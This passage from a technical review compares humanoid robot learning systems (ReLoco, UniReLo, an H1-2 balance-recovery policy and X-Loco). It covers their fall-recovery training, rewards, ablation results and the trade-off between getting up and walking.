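Fu and colleagues trained four versions for 20,000 iterations each. The get-up test used 1,250 fallen poses. In the push test, a force of 1,600 to 2,000 newtons knocked the moving robot over, and the robot had to stand up and follow its speed command again to within 0.3 m/s.

| Version | Speed error when walking | Get-up success | Push-recovery success |
|---|---|---|---|
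| No motion prior | 0.072 m/s | 0% | 8.24% |
| One prior for all postures | 0.860 m/s | 94.64% | 92.32% |
| Prior depends on posture, one output | 0.149 m/s | 90.16% | 93.36% |
| Full ReLoco, two outputs | 0.127 m/s | 96.80% | 96.96% |

The version without a motion prior followed speed commands best but failed every trial of the get-up test, though it did stand up again and resume its task after about 8% of the pushes. If it used the same starting poses as the others, as the matched settings suggest, it had plenty of data from the floor and still learned very little from it. The height reward gives a robot on the floor little guidance, since a torso at 0.2 meters earns only 0.01 of a possible 1. The assistance force may also have hidden the problem, because it doesn't fade until the robot succeeds.

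The time spent on the floor didn't prevent accurate walking either. The full policy's velocity error is 0.055 m/s higher than that of the version without a prior, but this seems to come from imitating recordings, since its joint movements were much closer to the recorded ones.

The second row is odd because a policy with an average error of 0.86 m/s passed a test with a 0.3 m/s limit more than 92% of the time. The error may come mainly from a few commands, such as the fastest ones, since large errors dominate this kind of average.

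Recorded human movements transferred to the robot often put parts of its body below the floor, so Fu and colleagues first had a motion tracker perform them in simulation and used the resulting motions as references. After 20,000 iterations, get-up success was about 95% with these references and 85% with the originals.

These experiments show that the motion prior matters for getting up. They don't measure the effect of wider coverage on its own, because none of them varied the share of fallen starts, the strength of the shoves or the ending rule.

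One comparison tested ReLoco against other get-up controllers from random fallen poses. ReLoco succeeded in 98.3% of trials and HoST in 99.9%. A tracker trained on a single get-up recording succeeded in only 49.7%, although it succeeded in every trial from that recording's starting pose. HoST was also faster than ReLoco, at 1.57 seconds against 2.02, but its motors did more than three times as much mechanical work.

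#### Kicking Tiangong 3.0

The real Tiangong 3.0 is 1.70 meters tall and weighs 64.5 kg. Fu and colleagues kicked it 47 times while it stood. It stayed up in five trials, and in 34 it fell and got back up. In the other eight, its hardware protection triggered immediately and ended the test.

So the policy succeeded every time it could try, though its true success rate could still be as low as about 90%. For someone using the robot, the eight shutdowns also count as failures, because the policy can't recover from a fall if the impact has switched off its control.

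The robot was kicked another 21 times while walking or running. It stayed upright 16 times, fell and resumed its task four times, and went into protection once. It also walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes without falling.

### UniReLo: choosing fallen poses by terrain

Getting up on a slope is harder to combine with walking, because a robot can reach full height with its feet badly placed and then slide. UniReLo, the G1 system by Xu and colleagues, trains on flat ground, gravel and slopes of 10 and 15 degrees. It replaces ReLoco's switch with a gradual measure of progress, α, which rises from 0 when the robot has fallen to 1 when it is ready to walk. A robot that stands at full height but slips, drifts downhill or has its weight outside its feet gets a lower α.

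The task reward is then

R = (1 − α) R_rise + α R_walk

where R_rise rewards height and an upright body, and R_walk rewards following commands. Three discriminators judge snippets of one, five and ten frames, and α also sets their weights. At α = 0.5, the five-frame discriminator has two thirds of the weight and the other two have a sixth each.

The simulator draws combinations of a fallen pose j and a terrain with a probability proportional to

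λ_v (1 − V) + λ_i I_j + λ_u / √(N + 1)

where V is the policy's recent score for that combination, scaled from 0 to 1, N counts how often it has come up, and the three λ values are fixed weights. I_j is the variance of the pose's success rate across terrains. If the robot gets up from a pose 90% of the time on flat ground and gravel, 50% on the gentle slope and 10% on the steep one, I_j is 0.11. If its success rate is the same everywhere, I_j is zero. Training therefore concentrates on poses that are difficult, rarely used or sensitive to the ground.

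Xu and colleagues removed one component at a time. In the test, the robot had to get up and walk forward at 0.25 m/s without falling again. The figures below are averages over starts with the robot on its front, back and side, and the tracking error has no unit.

| Version | Success, flat | Success, 15° slope | Tracking error, flat | Tracking error, 15° slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UniReLo | 98.0% | 89.2% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
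| Fallen poses drawn uniformly | 92.4% | 65.2% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| No reward for stable footing | 95.7% | 70.1% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| One discriminator | 95.4% | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Abrupt switching between discriminators | 96.6% | 76.0% | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The second row shows the effect of the choice of fallen starts alone, which ReLoco's experiments don't isolate. Uniform sampling lowered performance by 5.6 percentage points on flat ground and 24.0 on the steep slope, more than removing any other component did. It lowered performance by 14.6 points on gravel and 18.3 on the gentler slope.

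The version trained on better-chosen falls also walked better afterwards. One possible reason is that a robot that gets up sooner spends more of its episode walking, so the policy collects more data on both skills. But 0.25 m/s is a slow walk, and the tracking error includes only trials in which the robot got as far as walking. Both versions trained on fallen poses, so the comparison doesn't show how the robot would walk if it had trained without them.

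Abrupt switching made the real G1 return to get-up movements after it had stood up, and then fall again. Fu and colleagues also switch abruptly, but Tiangong 3.0 kept or resumed its task in all 20 trials that the hardware protection didn't cut short. The problem may therefore depend on slopes or other details of UniReLo.

### An H1-2 that has to fall again once it stands

Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, included falls in the training of the Unitree H1-2. Episodes start with the robot standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. Once it is upright, a strong push knocks it down, and it has to get up again. The pushes can produce postures that aren't among the starting ones, such as lying face down with an arm underneath.

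The reward includes a measure from classical robotics, the capture point, which is where the robot would have to step to stop itself from falling:

ξ = p + v / √(g / h)

Here p is the horizontal position of the center of mass, v its horizontal velocity, h its height and g the acceleration of gravity. If the center of mass is 1 meter up and moving forward at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 16 centimeters ahead of it. The reward is higher when this point lies between or under the robot's feet. The critic also receives the capture point during training, but the policy doesn't.

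Simulated motors start with ten times the torque of the real ones, and this gradually falls to the real level. HoST and HumanUP similarly give the robot more freedom early in training and add limits later.

An episode continues after a fall, but it ends after a hard torso impact or when the robot gets stuck, meaning that its center of mass hasn't risen for two seconds. By the end of training, 93.4% of episodes reached the time limit and 6.7% ended because the robot was stuck, so hard impacts ended almost none.

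Poddar and colleagues also report a 93.4% recovery rate over 10,000 simulated trials. In MuJoCo, a different simulator, the robot got up from all five starting poses when nothing disturbed it. With pushes of more than 100 newtons, it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of trials that began lying or sitting. The test's posture requirement was loose, since a trial could pass with the torso tilted by up to 72 degrees.

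Their only ablation removed the critic's balance inputs, the capture-point rewards and the whole training schedule together, and the robot then never got up from the floor. The cause may be the missing balance terms or the missing extra torque, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated falls.

The real H1-2 got up in all ten attempts, but in three of them its joints then began to oscillate rapidly and the operators intervened. Poddar and colleagues attribute the oscillation to a mismatch in damping between the simulated and the real robot. A real robot can therefore still shake in a state that training covers well.

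This policy takes no speed commands and steps only to keep its balance, so one can't tell from its results whether learning to get up makes walking worse.

### X-Loco: copying a walker and a recoverer

The conflict between rewards disappears if the final policy is trained without rewards. *X-Loco* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) first trains three specialists for the G1: one walks over slopes, pits and stairs, one gets up, and one climbs boxes and rolls under bars. Each has its own reward. The walking specialist loses 15 points per collision, more than the 10 it can earn by following its speed commands perfectly, while the recovery specialist has no collision penalty.

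A fourth network, the student, then learns to copy the three specialists through a method called distillation. At each step, the software picks the specialist that suits the situation and adjusts the student to reduce the squared difference between their commands. If the robot's head is below 1.1 meters, the student copies the recovery specialist. Otherwise it copies the walking specialist, unless a box or bar is nearby.

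Early in training, the specialists also control the simulated robot part of the time. Otherwise, the student would reach states that the specialists can't handle, where copying them would be pointless. The student takes over as it improves.

#### Falls in the middle of a movement

The selected specialist also determines which rule ends the episode, so when a robot falls while walking, the recovery rule applies. Wang and colleagues deliberately cause such falls by pushing the robot at vulnerable moments, such as during fast turns. In *ROOF*, by contrast, Lu and colleagues start every episode with all of the robot's speeds set to zero.

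Pushes can also leave the robot in a position from which the recovery specialist makes no progress, so an extra rule ends the episode if the head stays at nearly the same height for too long.

With the pushes, the student got up after 95.8% of severe disturbances, compared with 91.2% without them, so the failure rate fell by about half. This is the most direct evidence that falls during movement help beyond what fallen starting poses provide. However, the extra ending rule was added along with the pushes, so it may account for some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also don't report how well the version without pushes walked, so we can't tell whether the additional falls made walking worse.

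#### How well the student walks

| Policy | Slopes | Pits | Stairs | Average | Getting up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking specialist | 99.5% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.0% | – |
| MoRE, a walking policy with a camera | 99.2% | 84.4% | 92.6% | 92.1% | – |
| X-Loco student | 98.2% | 87.8% | 95.8% | 93.9% | 100% |
| AHC, walking and recovery without a camera | 96.8% | 40.3% | 27.8% | 55.0% | 100% |

The student did 5.1 percentage points worse than the walking specialist. Much of that gap may be due to sensors, since the specialist receives exact terrain heights and the robot's true speed, while the student relies on a noisy depth camera. MoRE, which also uses a camera but can't get up, is a fairer comparison, and the student did slightly better than it. AHC, the earlier system from *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues,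 2025), did well on slopes but poorly on stairs and pits, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its lack of a camera.

The structure of the student network mattered more for walking than for recovery. The final version blends two sub-networks, and replacing them with one plain network cut walking success from 93.9% to 69.2% but left recovery at 99.6%. Walking success was also low with three sub-networks, at 62.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the result. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues found that one of the two sub-networks specialized in getting up, while both were active in walking and climbing. When they used three sub-networks, one remained unused.

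### Whether walking pays for the wider coverage

These results don't clearly show that learning to get up must make a humanoid walk worse. ReLoco's most accurate walker appears to have trained with the same falls as the others, and X-Loco's student matched a policy that only walks. The main reason for caution is that when one plain network in X-Loco had to learn everything, it could still get up but walked worse.

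But nobody ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train the same network twice with the same walking reward and the same amount of walking data, once with falls and once without, and test both from an ordinary standing start. The κ experiment didn't make this comparison either. A second comparison with equal total training time would also be useful, because under a fixed budget, samples used for getting up can't be used for walking. Fu and colleagues trained with about 2 billion samples per run, more than ten times as many as Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal, so any harm to walking that appears in short runs could disappear in theirs.

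The simpler bodies that Qiu and colleagues trained for 5 million steps performed worse when falls no longer ended the episode. Those bodies had no recordings to imitate and no separate reward for getting up. The humanoid projects changed the reward as well as how episodes start and end, which may be why their performance did not drop.

Some of the tests went beyond the training conditions, but not far. The force in ReLoco's push test would change the robot's speed by 7 to 9 m/s if nothing resisted it, while the shoves in training added at most about 6 m/s. X-Loco's student trained on pits up to 0.3 meters high and was tested on pits of 0.3 to 0.4 meters, where it had its weakest walking result. Grass was the only new surface in UniReLo's tests on the real robot, and Xu and colleagues give no success rate for it.

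### A lifted or trapped robot in these four systems

None of the four projects tested a robot that was hanging from a hoist or held down by an object. Adding such scenes would require new rules for choosing rewards as well as a rope or a table, because the current rules cover only standing and fallen robots.

ReLoco would classify a robot hanging vertically with its torso above 0.9 meters as upright and reward it for moving at the commanded speed, which it can't do in the air. X-Loco would use the walking specialist as the teacher for a hanging robot with its head above 1.1 meters, although that specialist never trained on a hoist either. The student would learn to copy whatever commands the specialist produced there. Both systems would need a separate category for robots without ground support, with a reward or a teacher that favors keeping still.

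The new ending rules would end episodes early for pinned robots. An H1-2 under a table it couldn't move would count as stuck after two seconds without rising, and X-Loco's rule would end the episode once the robot's head stopped moving up or down. These rules save computing time on hopeless attempts, but they would also cut off a robot that had to slide sideways for several seconds before it could rise.
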